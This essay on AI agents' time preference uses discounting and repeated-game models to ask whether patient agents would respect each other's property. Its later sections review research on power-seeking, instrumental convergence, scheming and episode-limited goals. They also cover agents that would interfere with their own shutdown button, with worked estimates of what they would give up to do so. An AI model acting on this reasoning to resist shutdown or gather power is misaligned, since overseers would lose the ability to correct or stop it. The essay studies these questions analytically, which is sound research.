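# Time preference of AI agents and whether patience protects property

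## Discount rates, raids and repeated dealings

Time preference is the degree to which an agent cares less about a payoff because it comes later. Economists usually measure it in people by offering a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum after a wait. In AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, it may also affect how they treat each other's possessions. One question is whether training produces AI agents that care almost as much about later rewards as about immediate ones. Another is whether such patience would lead agents with no court or police above them to leave each other's holdings alone, a question of game theory that economists worked on long before anyone asked it about AI. Answering one question does not settle the other, since a patient agent may still have good reason to raid, that is, to try to take by force or stealth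 what another agent holds or has produced.

### Producing and taking

Economists who study property without an enforcer usually start from an agent that can put its resources into producing or taking. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, modelled contestants who balance using their own resources against fighting to gain or defend more. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, studied the same trade-off between production and coercion, and Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, separated weapons for attack from fortifications for defence. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026) continue this approach in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, arguing that conflict costs economies far more than the distortions from taxes and trade barriers that economists usually study.

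A model in *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) illustrates the difficulty. Suppose two agents have 10 units each and can turn each unit into either output or arms. All output goes into one pot, which one agent wins, and each agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total arms. If neither armed, the pot would hold 20, or 10 each on average. But then either agent could win nearly everything by making a tiny amount of arms, so the unarmed outcome is not an equilibrium (a state in which no agent gains by changing only its own plan). In equilibrium, each agent puts 5 units into arms, the pot shrinks to 10, and each expects 5. They lose half of what they could have produced, and neither gains an advantage.

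In some models of a single encounter, taking does not pay. Skaperdas found that conflict is not inevitable in a one-time interaction, and Grossman and Kim examine the possibility of an equilibrium in which nobody spends on offensive weapons and claims to property are fully secure. The hard case is one where each agent does better by taking, no matter what the other does. If the two will meet again, the victim can respond to a raid later, so the raider has to weigh today's gain against future losses, which count for less the more heavily it discounts the future.

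### Discount factors and discount rates

The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 counts as 9 today if it comes in the next period and 8.1 if it comes in two periods. The discount rate, ρ, expresses the same preference as the yearly rate at which a payoff loses value with delay, so a patient agent has a low rate. At 5% a year, a payoff keeps about 95% of its value if it is due in one year and about 61% if it is due in ten.

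The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this constant-rate scheme in 1937. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, note that Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way. Economists adopted the formula anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest.

A single discount rate can reflect quite different motives. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty, and "time preference" only for the preference for immediate over delayed utility. The risk of not receiving a payoff is therefore a reason for time discounting but not part of time preference. The Scottish economist John Rae recognized this difference in 1834. He observed that sailors, soldiers and people living in deadly climates spent freely, and that the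 same people lived economically once they moved to healthy parts of Europe. On Rae's account, much of what looked like a taste for the present was a sensible response to the chance of dying before they could use their savings.

*Infinitely Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, offers students two equivalent readings of the discount factor δ. Either the agent cares more about the near term than the long term, or it cares about both equally but the game has a fixed chance of ending after each round. An agent with δ = 0.9 could be mildly impatient, or perfectly patient and facing a 10% chance that each round is the last. An observer who sees only the agent's choices in the game cannot tell which. But the chance of the game ending depends on the agent's circumstances, so its δ can change even if its tastes never do.

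Samuelson's formula discounts exponentially, so each extra day of delay removes the same fraction of the remaining value. Results from experiments on people and pigeons fit a hyperbolic curve better, with value falling steeply at first and then more and more slowly. The usual form is V = A / (1 + kD), where A is the amount, D is the delay and k is the hyperbolic discount parameter. A higher k means less patience.

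Frederick and colleagues give the standard illustration: someone may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. A hyperbolic discounter divides a sum delayed by D days by 1 + kD. If k is 0.2 per day, tomorrow's $110 is worth $91.67, less than $100 now. With both sums delayed another 30 days, the $100 is worth $14.29 and the $110 is worth $15.28, so the preference reverses. An exponential discounter that multiplies value by 0.833 for each day of delay also takes the $100 now, but its preference never reverses. It values the two distant sums at 42 and 39 cents and still picks the earlier one. Such tiny values make it implausible to read a steep one-day preference as a constant daily rate.

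Estimates of people's discount rates vary enormously with the delay. When Richard Thaler asked subjects in a 1981 study how much money they would need later in place of $15 now, the median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. Frederick and colleagues convert these into yearly rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Many took such figures as direct evidence of hyperbolic discounting, but Daniel Read later found that people discounted a two-year interval less than its three eight-month parts combined, while the rates for the three parts were about equal. The pattern may therefore come from how people treat long and short intervals rather than from a rate that falls with time. Rates also vary with the amount at stake. In Thaler's data, the one-year rate was 139% for $15 and 29% for $3,000. A person's discount rate therefore describes, at best, a particular kind of choice, and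 the same caution applies when assigning a rate to a machine.

### A basic raid game

Two agents meet once per period, and each either respects the other's possessions or raids them. One agent's payoffs are:

| | The other respects | The other raids |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent respects** | 10 | 4 |
| **Agent raids** | 14 | 6 |

If the agents meet only once, each does better by raiding, whatever the other does. It gets 14 instead of 10 if the other leaves it alone, and 6 instead of 4 if the other raids. Both therefore raid and get 6, although each would have got 10 if neither had raided. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

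Now let the meetings go on without a fixed end, and let each agent follow a trigger strategy: respect the other's possessions until the other raids, and raid in every period from then on. An agent that keeps to the agreement receives 10 in every period, a stream worth 10 / (1 − δ) today. An agent that raids receives 14 once and 6 in every later period, which is worth 14 + 6δ / (1 − δ). Respect is at least as good when

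10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 6δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (14 − 10) / (14 − 6) = 0.5. This is the critical discount factor, the lowest at which the agreement enforces itself. At δ = 0.9 respect is worth 100 and a raid only 68. At δ = 0.5 both are worth 20. At δ = 0.4 respect is worth about 16.7 and a raid 18, and the agreement breaks down.

Comparing a raid's gain with its later losses gives the same threshold more simply. The raider gains 4 once, then loses 4 in every later period by earning 6 instead of 10. Respect for property therefore holds when all the later periods together, after discounting, count for at least as much as the present one.

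The threat behind the agreement is believable because, once both agents expect raids, each gets 6 by raiding and only 4 by respecting. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, introduced strategies of this kind, in which the players return permanently to the equilibrium of the single encounter after any breach. No threat could be harsher in this game, because an agent can always secure 6 by raiding, so no other strategy would sustain unbroken respect when δ is below 0.5. Looser arrangements can still last at lower values. For example, two agents that take turns raiding each other average 9 each over time, and they can sustain this pattern down to δ = 0.25.

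The punishment need not last forever, but a shorter one works only if the agents are more patient. If they return to mutual respect after two periods of raiding, the critical discount factor rises to about 0.62; after three periods, it is about 0.54. One period of retaliation never suffices, however patient the agents are, because the raider loses only the 4 it gained, and loses it later.

The general result behind the example is the folk theorem. Informally, if the players of an endlessly repeated game are patient enough, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each player more than the least the others can hold it to. The classical version relied on punishments that the punishers might not want to carry out when the time came. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) showed that the theorem still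 holds when every threat has to be credible and players discount the future. For two players it holds without further conditions, and for larger groups it holds if the game leaves enough room to reward those who carry out a punishment.

The theorem allows many possible outcomes. In the raid game, an agent can't be held below an average of 6, so any feasible pair of averages above 6 qualifies. For example, the first agent could raid in every second period while the second puts up with it, for averages of 12 and 7. With enough patience, this tribute is as stable as mutual respect. Raiding in every period is also an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor. A high δ therefore makes respect possible but doesn't determine which outcome two agents settle into.

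The argument also requires an open-ended relationship. Suppose both agents know that they will meet exactly 100 times. At the hundredth meeting no later punishment is possible, so both raid. They know this at the ninety-ninth meeting, so restraint gains them nothing there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting. Fudenberg and Maskin note that people nonetheless tend to cooperate in long finite games, and they build on an explanation that other theorists had proposed. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to an unusual strategy, such as punishing raids even when that leaves it worse off, then a reputation is worth keeping and cooperation can return for much of the game.

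### Patience and the chance of meeting again

The two readings of the discount factor can be put into one formula. Call the result the effective discount factor:

effective δ = exp(−ρ × period length) × chance of meeting again

The first term is pure time preference applied to the time between dealings. The second is the chance that the same two parties will deal again. The time between dealings may be where AI agents differ most from the firms and states economists had in mind, because software can act and respond quickly.

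For an agent with a discount rate of 5% a year that deals with its neighbour every day, the first term is about 0.9999, far above 0.5. Impatience alone would lower it to 0.5 only if the rate were about 253 a year, or 25,300%. Thaler's subjects, at 345% a year over one month, had a daily factor of about 0.99, and would have to wait some 73 days between dealings before their impatience undid the agreement. If the agents deal every minute, the required rate is about 36 million per cent a year. Steep hyperbolic discounting does not change the conclusion much. An agent with k = 0.2 per day, the one that took $100 now over $110 tomorrow, would gain 4 from a raid but lose more than that over the next two days (3.33 and 2.86 in today's terms).

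The chance of meeting again can matter far more than the discount rate. If the 5% agent has a 60% chance, after each dealing, of never meeting its neighbour again, its effective discount factor falls to 0.4 and respect fails. Respect would also fail for an agent with no time preference. A 60% daily chance of parting has the same effect on the choice as a discount rate of about 33,400% a year. Even a 1% daily chance is equivalent to roughly 367% a year, about the rate Thaler's impatient subjects showed.

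The table compares these cases for agents that deal daily. The last column gives the combined weight of all later dealings relative to one present dealing, δ / (1 − δ). The basic raid game requires a weight of at least 1.

| Yearly discount rate | Chance of meeting again | Effective discount factor | Weight of all later dealings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | certain | 0.9999 | about 7,300 |
| 345% | certain | 0.99 | about 105 |
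| 5% | 99% | 0.99 | about 98 |
| 25,300% | certain | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.67 |

For fast agents, the expected length of the relationship can matter far more than impatience. If an agent deals with a neighbour every day, a yearly discount rate of 5% gives the same result in the basic game as one of 345%, both when the neighbour will still be there tomorrow and when it will probably be gone. When time preference is negligible, the condition for respect is that the agent expects, on average, at least one more dealing with the same party after the present one.

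Time preference matters again when the prize is large. The basic game sets the gain from a raid equal to one day's loss afterwards, but a raid might instead carry off a stockpile that took the victim years to build. The weights in the last column then give the largest prize the agreement can withstand. With a neighbour certain to stay, an agent that discounts at 5% a year would refrain from any raid worth less than about 7,300 days, or twenty years, of later losses. At 345% a year, it would raid for anything worth more than about 105 days of losses. So patience could determine whether long-term neighbours with a lot to steal keep the peace.

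All of these figures assume that the victim of a raid can still retaliate. In *A Model of the Origins of Basic Property Rights*, Muthoo also models two players without a state, but asks when a right to the fruits of one's labour can emerge and be made secure, given the players' skills at fighting and producing. If a victory removes the loser from future contests, the later losses in the calculation shrink or disappear, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that a party that cares a great deal about the future may then choose to fight.

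## The case that trained agents will be patient

There are four main reasons to expect capable AI agents to be patient. First, people discount partly because they may not live to enjoy a later payoff, whereas an AI agent could estimate that risk instead of having a fixed preference for the present. Second, people forecast badly, which can make a patient person look impatient. Third, developers train AI agents on longer and longer tasks that reward planning. Fourth, agents that save and stay in operation end up holding more than agents that don't. An older argument, instrumental convergence, holds that agents with very different goals will want the same means, such as survival and resources. This seems to imply patience too, but patience may be one of the argument's assumptions.

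### Mortality and poor forecasts

If part of human impatience is a habit formed under risks like those John Rae's sailors and soldiers faced, it may persist after the risks have gone. Suppose a payoff due in thirty years has a 2% chance of being lost each year. Its weight today should be about 0.55, rising to 0.97 if the yearly risk falls to 0.1%. An agent that estimates the risk afresh would make this change, while a person who discounts by 2% a year out of habit would still use 0.55.

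This argument supports patience only where the risks are low, and an AI agent may face high ones. Its developer may replace it within months, and its user may end the task tomorrow. An agent that expects a 50% chance of replacement within the year, and cares only about what it receives itself, should count next year's payoff at half its value. Replacement matters less if the agent wants something to be true of the world, such as a forest still standing in 2100, because the agent values that outcome equally whether or not it is there to see it. Software can also copy itself exactly, so Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, expects that such agents may care less about preserving a particular copy than about preserving their goals. The mortality argument is therefore strongest for agents whose goals could outlast them.

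Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explain in *Myopia and Discounting* how an agent with no time preference can look impatient. Their agent estimates the value of a future event by running a noisy but unbiased simulation, then combines the result with its prior expectation. The noisier the simulation, the more it relies on the prior. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay and the prior expectation is zero, the agent on average values a payoff A, delayed by D days, at A / (1 + αD). This is the hyperbolic formula with α in place of k, where α is the noise variance added per day divided by the variance of the prior.

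With α = 0.2 per day, the agent on average takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, just like the hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2. If its simulations improve until α = 0.02, it values tomorrow's $110 at $107.84 and waits, though its preferences haven't changed. In the model, agents discount less if they are more intelligent, have more relevant experience or think longer about the choice. If AI agents make decisions in a similar way, progress in forecasting should make them look more patient.

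However, Gabaix and Laibson assume that the agent is perfectly patient. Better forecasting would remove the apparent impatience but not any real preference for the present. The effect would also vary by subject, so an agent that forecasts software projects well and politics badly would seem more patient about software projects. Poor forecasting doesn't always favour the present, either. Noise pulls the agent's estimate of a distant payoff towards its prior expectation, so payoffs below that expectation look better than they are. For example, if the agent's prior expectation is 10 and a payoff is really worth 4, then at α = 0.2 it will value that payoff at 7 on average when it is five days away.

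### Longer tasks and growing holdings

Training may reward patience. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, the developer usually chooses a discount factor, which multiplies the weight of a reward for each step of delay. If the only reward comes after 1,000 steps, a factor of 0.99 reduces its weight to about 0.00004, which leaves the agent almost nothing to learn from. With a factor of 0.999 the weight is 0.37, and with 0.9999 it is 0.90. Developers who want agents to finish long tasks therefore have a reason to choose factors very close to 1, which favours agents that give up early gains for later success.

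But the developer's discount factor is a setting of the training algorithm, and the agent need not adopt it as a preference. Training also usually adds up reward over a limited episode, so it may teach patience only within that episode. The ability to complete longer tasks doesn't by itself show that a model is patient either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured in skilled people's working time, that a model completes half the time. A longer time horizon is evidence of greater ability, but a model that can complete long tasks may still prefer earlier rewards.

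Developers can try to train agents that don't care how long they run, but this can reduce performance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to collect coins in small grid worlds without preferring shorter or longer runs. In one of Thorstad's examples, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. Ordinarily trained agents tend to press the button and collect both coins in the grid. The neutral agents choose the short run about half the time, and would do so however many coins lay beyond the button. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a safety tax. Competition could therefore push developers towards agents that value longer runs.

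The same example shows that an agent can plan patiently for the time it has without trying to run longer. Within a run of a given length, Cullen and colleagues' agents still learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible, which can mean passing up a nearby coin for several later ones.

Even if training doesn't make agents patient, selection among them might leave most wealth with the patient ones. In a textbook model of saving, an agent with a yearly discount factor of δ spends a share 1 − δ of its wealth each year and invests the rest. The model assumes that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of utility. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year on what they invest. With a δ of 0.99, an agent's wealth grows by almost 4% a year, while with a δ of 0.95 it shrinks by about 0.25%. After a century, the patient agent holds more than 98% of their combined wealth.

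This argument works only if agents own what they earn and survive long enough for differences in saving to compound. Today developers and users choose which models to run based on usefulness, not savings. Selection also rewards saving whatever the reason for it, so an impatient agent would do as well as a patient one if a fixed rule made it invest as much. The most important problem in a world without an enforcer is that the argument assumes savings are safe. A patient agent's large stockpile is an attractive target, and an impatient raider may grow rich by taking it.

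### What instrumental convergence assumes

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include improving themselves and making their actions approximate rational economic behaviour. Omohundro also expected almost all such systems to protect their goals from modification, prevent harm to themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis about instrumental convergence. For survival, goals and resources, his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

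1. An agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. If it still exists later, still has the goal and has more resources, it can do more to achieve the goal.
3. It therefore has a reason now to survive, to keep its goal and to gather resources, almost whatever the goal is.
4. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to do these things.

Step 1 already includes a concern for the future, and nothing in the argument explains why an agent would have one. An agent that cares only about the paperclips made in the next hour has a reason to survive the hour, but no reason to build a factory that opens next year. The argument does show that an agent that cares about the future will behave patiently, for example by saving and investing, even if its goal has nothing to do with wealth.

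Bostrom allows for impatient agents in two notes. In one, he lists a very high discount rate as one reason a superintelligent agent without rivals might not develop a technology. In the other, he argues that discounting the future would not eventually stop an agent from expanding into space, because it shrinks the present cost of later expeditions by the same factor as the present value of the resources they would reach.

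Suppose a probe takes 1 unit of resources to send and brings back 5 units after ten years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the return is worth about 3 units at launch, so sending the probe is worthwhile, and it is just as worthwhile a century later. At 20% a year, the return is worth only 0.68 units at launch, so the agent never sends a probe. The break-even rate is about 16%. Bostrom's point is that discounting gives an agent no reason to stop expanding later if expansion is worthwhile now. Whether it is worthwhile now still depends on the agent's patience.

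Goal preservation could produce some patience, but only in agents that discount hyperbolically. An exponential discounter that protects its present goals also protects its impatience, since by its current preferences it gains nothing by caring more about later payoffs. A hyperbolic discounter, however, expects its preferences to reverse. With k = 0.2 per day, for example, it values a payoff tomorrow at 0.83 of the same payoff today, but a payoff in 31 days at 0.97 of the same payoff in 30 days. If it can lock in its present ranking of those later payoffs, then a month from now it will accept a one-day delay for a gain of 3%, instead of demanding 20%. An agent that can edit itself could therefore become more patient over time even if it does not want to be patient today.

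Whether rational agents must protect their goals is also disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. One participant in the online discussion of the paper replied that AI agents will plausibly have self-preserving preferences anyway, because people roughly do and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI without them. The commenter's sample formula adds up how much the agent now values each later state, with no discount for delay, so the reply also assumes a patient agent.

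### Discount factors in the power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave a mathematical version of the convergence argument. They model the world as a set of states that an agent moves between by acting, and ask which actions are best under most reward functions the agent might have. They define power at a state as roughly the average value that the best plan from there would achieve across many reward functions. An agent that keeps more options open usually has more power in this sense. Turner and colleagues don't derive the discount factor, but let it vary between 0 and 1 and prove results for different values.

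In a simplified version of their main example, an agent at a fork can go left through a hallway to a single room, or right through another hallway to a choice of two rooms. It passes through the hallway once and then stays in a room for good. Each hallway and each room gives its own random reward between 0 and 1 that stays the same in every period, and the agent knows all the rewards in advance. The table gives the chance that going right is the better choice.

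| Discount factor | Chance that going right is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 66.6% |
| near 1 | 66.7% |

At a discount factor of 0, only the hallways count, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Near 1, the hallways hardly matter, and the better of two rooms beats a single room two times out of three. Most of this effect appears by 0.5. This fits a result Turner and colleagues prove for every discount factor, that if one action leads to a copy of everything the other offers, and more, most reward functions favour it or are indifferent. Agents need not be very patient to prefer keeping options open when the larger set of options is available as soon as the smaller one.

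Patience matters more when the better options are further away. Suppose the agent can go left and immediately choose between two rooms, or go right through a hallway that leads to ten. The best of two random rewards averages 0.67 and the best of ten averages 0.91, but the hallway's own reward averages only 0.5. Averaged over possible rewards, going right is better only if the discount factor is above about 0.41. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly suggests that optimal agents with a low discount factor might tend to gather short-term power, and very patient ones long-term power.

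The broadest results concern an agent with a discount factor of exactly 1, which cares only about its average reward in the long run. Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend to head for parts of the world with more places to end up, and so tend to avoid shutdown, which leaves only one. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions would make it better to stay alive than to die at once, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score. Turner and colleagues also show that an action that gains strictly more power at a discount factor of 1 still does so at factors close enough to 1. They conjecture but do not prove that optimal agents with those discount factors will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. The theorems apply to optimal behaviour in finite, fully observable worlds, and Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify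 a good reward function rather than an arbitrary one.

A later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar also requires patience. As Thorstad explains it, they take a reward function under which an agent would choose shutdown, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the discount factor is high enough, shutdown is no longer the best choice. Assuming that all reward functions consistent with training are equally likely, they conclude that agents are very likely to avoid shutdown in some new situations. Thorstad finds that assumption implausible, because current models apply what they learn to similar situations. Even if the assumption holds, the theorem describes what sufficiently patient agents would do and gives no reason to expect agents to be patient.

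### The price of avoiding shutdown

Patience also affects how much an agent would give up to stay in operation. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) considered an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. He assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it doesn't care about tampering with the button as such. In Thorstad's restatement, Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably act to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects from continuing to run over what it expects from shutdown, and will reliably try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference.

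Adding a discount factor δ to this set-up shows that a more patient agent will give up more to influence its own shutdown. Suppose the agent gains 1 in every period in which it runs and nothing after shutdown. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance that its run ends after the present period, and if it interferes, the chance is 10%. Otherwise it runs on indefinitely. Interfering is then worth 0.4 times the total weight of all later periods, which is δ / (1 − δ). To interfere, the agent would give up at most 0.4 of a period's gain at δ = 0.5, 3.6 periods' gains at 0.9, and nearly 40 at 0.99.

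Thorstad objects that this leaves out the information a shutdown request gives the agent. His dog would rather eat whatever it has picked up on a walk, but it drops it when asked. Similarly, an AI agent may prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once a person has asked it to, partly because the request is evidence that continuing will do harm. Suppose that after a request the agent sees a 30% chance that its work will do harm worth −3 in every later period, and a 70% chance that it will go on gaining 1 per period. Continuing is then worth −0.2 per period on average. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would count that as a total loss of 1.8, and one with a factor of 0.99 as a loss of nearly 20, so the more patient agent would have the stronger preference for being shut down.

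Patience therefore magnifies whichever preference the agent has. Thornley and Thorstad disagree about whether an agent would believe the warning and care about the harm. A defender of Thornley's argument could say that a badly misaligned agent would do neither. Thorstad accepts that this would answer his objection, but thinks the claim needs its own defence, since an agent that fails to do everything people want may still care whether a catastrophe happens.

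### Random goals and waiting

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that instrumental convergence follows even for a highly intelligent agent whose desires are unknown. He distinguishes between what is useful to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws a similar distinction. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Likewise, a patient agent may see that another agent's possessions would be useful and still have reasons not to raid them.

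Gallow also gives an example of an impatient goal. If an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving its own intelligence or hoarding resources would just delay the milk. He finds that an agent whose desires were a random sample from all possible desires would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices open for later. He does not find a general tendency towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

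The tendency to keep choices open looks like patience. In one of Gallow's examples, a different prize is on offer each day, and the agent can either take it and end the game or wait. With five prizes, an agent with random desires waits on the first day about 80% of the time, because each prize is equally likely to be its favourite. This result depends on sampling desires with no time preference, so that a prize on the fifth day is as attractive, on average, as one on the first. If the prizes have random values between 0 and 1 and the agent discounts them by a factor of 0.9 a day, it waits on the first day 63% of the time. With a factor of 0.5, it waits 27% of the time.

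One reply to Gallow is that nobody will deploy an agent with random desires. He accepts as a fair concern that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want that task than any other particular thing, but he sets the point aside. If developers train agents mainly on long projects, the agents' goals may lie further in the future than random goals would, which would make survival and resources more useful to them. But many commercial tasks resemble the milk delivery, since customers usually want the result soon. How far into the future the goals lie depends on what the developer rewards, so we can't infer it from general arguments about intelligence.

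### Long-term thinking in short-term agents

Some participants in online discussions of AI alignment make the bolder claim that it is very hard to get a capable agent that is not patient. They argue that agents with short-term and long-term goals would think about rocks in the same way, because rocks behave the same for both. The two would also come to think about the long term in the same way, because the skills needed to bring about large effects are general. They add that nobody knows how to separate the ability to think about long-term effects from caring about them. On this view, if we searched for programs that could think well about the long term, the first thousand we found would also care about it. These participants consider a short-sighted agent possible but unnatural, and think a developer can't get one simply by choosing a short-term training objective.

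Critics offer the counterexample of a paperclip-maker that always prefers one paperclip now to a hundred a minute from now. It could reason well about next year and still have no wish to affect it. Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal supports this reply. Those who expect trained agents to be patient agree that such an agent is possible, but they think training is unlikely to produce it.

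Another participant suggested that a rational agent's discount rate should end up matching reality, for instance the rate at which paperclips decay or the market rate of interest. An impatient agent might therefore act patiently when it can trade. If it can lend, and borrow against its future earnings, at 5% a year, it should accept any investment that returns more than 5%, however impatient it is, because it can borrow to spend today and repay the loan from the return with money left over. But it would still spend its wealth sooner than a patient agent would. The argument also requires loans, which are hard to get where nobody enforces repayment.

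The claim that training tends to produce agents with long-term goals is a prediction, and its supporters offer no theorem or experiment for it. It is plausible for agents that choose their own projects over months, since they would need to keep caring about distant results to do the work well. It is less plausible for agents that get a fresh task every few minutes, with no memory of the last one and no reward for what happens afterwards.

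## The case that training makes agents short-sighted

During training, a developer adds up an agent's reward over an episode and then adjusts the model, so nothing that happens later can affect that adjustment. An agent trained this way may learn to plan very well up to the end of an episode and to care about nothing beyond it. Many agents also learn under a discount factor that shrinks later rewards within the episode, though this probably matters less for language models.

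### What the discount factor does in training

In reinforcement learning, the return of a plan is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor δ once for every step of delay. At δ = 0.9, a plan that earns 1 now and 10 three steps later has a return of 1 + 0.9³ × 10 = 8.29, which beats a plan that earns 5 now and nothing afterwards. Training favours the immediate 5 when δ is below about 0.74. At δ = 0.5, for example, the first plan's return is only 2.25.

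Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, describe reinforcement-learning agents as "made impatient by design" and note that the field treats the discount factor mostly as a setting chosen for computational convenience. Discounting is convenient because it keeps returns finite in a task with no end. Without it, an agent that earns 1 per step and an agent that earns 2 both have infinite returns, so the totals can't rank them. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, the returns are 100 and 200.

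Discounting also reduces noise in the total reward. If each reward varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the undiscounted total over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 32, against about 7 at δ = 0.99. Some methods also converge faster with heavier discounting. Value iteration, for example, estimates the value of each state in repeated passes, and each pass multiplies the largest error by at most δ. Halving an error therefore takes at most 7 passes at δ = 0.9, but can take 69 at δ = 0.99.

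A developer might choose a low discount factor for any of these reasons while caring as much about the thousandth step as the first, but the setting still shapes what the agent learns. Tannira and Bettencourt's general rule is to wait as long as a reward grows faster than the agent discounts it. Suppose a crop adds one unit per step and can be harvested only once. The best time to harvest is after about 10 steps at δ = 0.9 and after about 100 at δ = 0.99. A developer who picked 0.9 to speed up learning gets an agent that harvests about a tenth of what it could have had by waiting until step 100.

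This argument is weaker for language models. Their developers often score a finished answer once and use that score to adjust every token (a word or piece of a word) in it, which amounts to a discount factor of 1. A discount factor of 1 doesn't guarantee patience, though. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) kept the discount factor of 1.0 from earlier published code for a small grid world, but in some runs the training code cut off all reward after a single step, so those agents had no reason to look further ahead.

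### Full patience up to a boundary

If a developer applies no discount within an episode and counts no rewards after it, the agent has no single rate of impatience. The table compares the weight this agent gives to a reward with the weight given by an ordinary discounter whose episode never ends.

| Delay before the reward | δ = 0.99, no end | No discount, 100 steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.99 | 1 |
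| 50 steps | 0.61 | 1 |
| 99 steps | 0.37 | 1 |
| 500 steps | 0.007 | 0 |

The agent with 100 steps left would let the crop grow for 99 steps, and during that time it would look very patient. At its last step it would harvest everything, even if the crop were about to double or harvesting would destroy the field.

The hard part is knowing where an episode ends. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes the "intuitive episode", the unit a developer finds natural, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user, from the "incentivized episode", the period over which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because no later consequence could have affected the model. It may be far shorter than six months, and it may also be longer than the intuitive episode.

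Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a test. Each day, an agent either takes 1 unit of reward for itself or gives 10 units to the next day's agent. The test is whether training teaches the agent to give even if the developer treats each day as an episode. An agent that cared about its total reward would give at any daily discount factor above 0.1, so taking the 1 suggests that the agent gives almost no weight to the next day's reward.

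Krueger and colleagues ran this test in 2020 with simple agents. Carlsmith reports that ordinary policy-gradient training, which makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward within the episode, taught the agents to take the reward of 1. This supports the view that training can produce short-sighted behaviour even when patience would bring ten times the reward.

Another common method, Q-learning, sometimes did the opposite. It keeps a running estimate of the reward each action has brought. An agent that has been giving for a while tends to start its days with the 10 from the day before, so giving comes to look profitable, even though the method is designed to ignore later days. With suitable settings, agents in some runs gave almost 90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues also found that a form of training that selects among a population of agents favoured giving.

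Carlsmith gives a simpler example of such selection. If a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keeps the one that does best in the last game, agents that sacrifice early games to do better in later ones have an advantage. Developers can therefore reward patience across episodes by accident, and have to check the whole training process to rule this out.

### Goals that outlast the episode

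The main reply is that a model's goals may extend further into the future than its rewards. If a developer rewards a model for collecting gold coins within ten minutes, the goals "collect coins in the next ten minutes" and "collect as many coins as possible, ever" may lead to the same actions throughout training, and so earn the same reward. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so can't have selected anyone for concern about the next trillion years, yet some people have that concern.

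Carlsmith gives several reasons why training might produce the longer-term goal. Goals don't normally have a time limit, so a model trained to solve mathematics problems in five minutes may still want the problem solved in the sixth. A model may also measure time in units such as simulated steps or tokens, which don't correspond to calendar time, making it hard to learn a goal that ends exactly when the developer's episode does. Finally, a model with a mix of short-term impulses might reflect on them and settle on a longer-term goal, as some people do after studying moral philosophy. Carlsmith gives this last reason less weight because plenty of reflective people keep short-term goals.

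However, a model with a long-term goal loses reward whenever it pursues that goal at the expense of the current episode. Carlsmith imagines the mathematics model spending its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. This might be the better plan for getting the problem solved eventually, but the model would score nothing, and training would push it away from such plans. A developer can also create these conflicts deliberately, by offering a choice between fewer coins now and more after the episode, and train against any model that chooses to wait.

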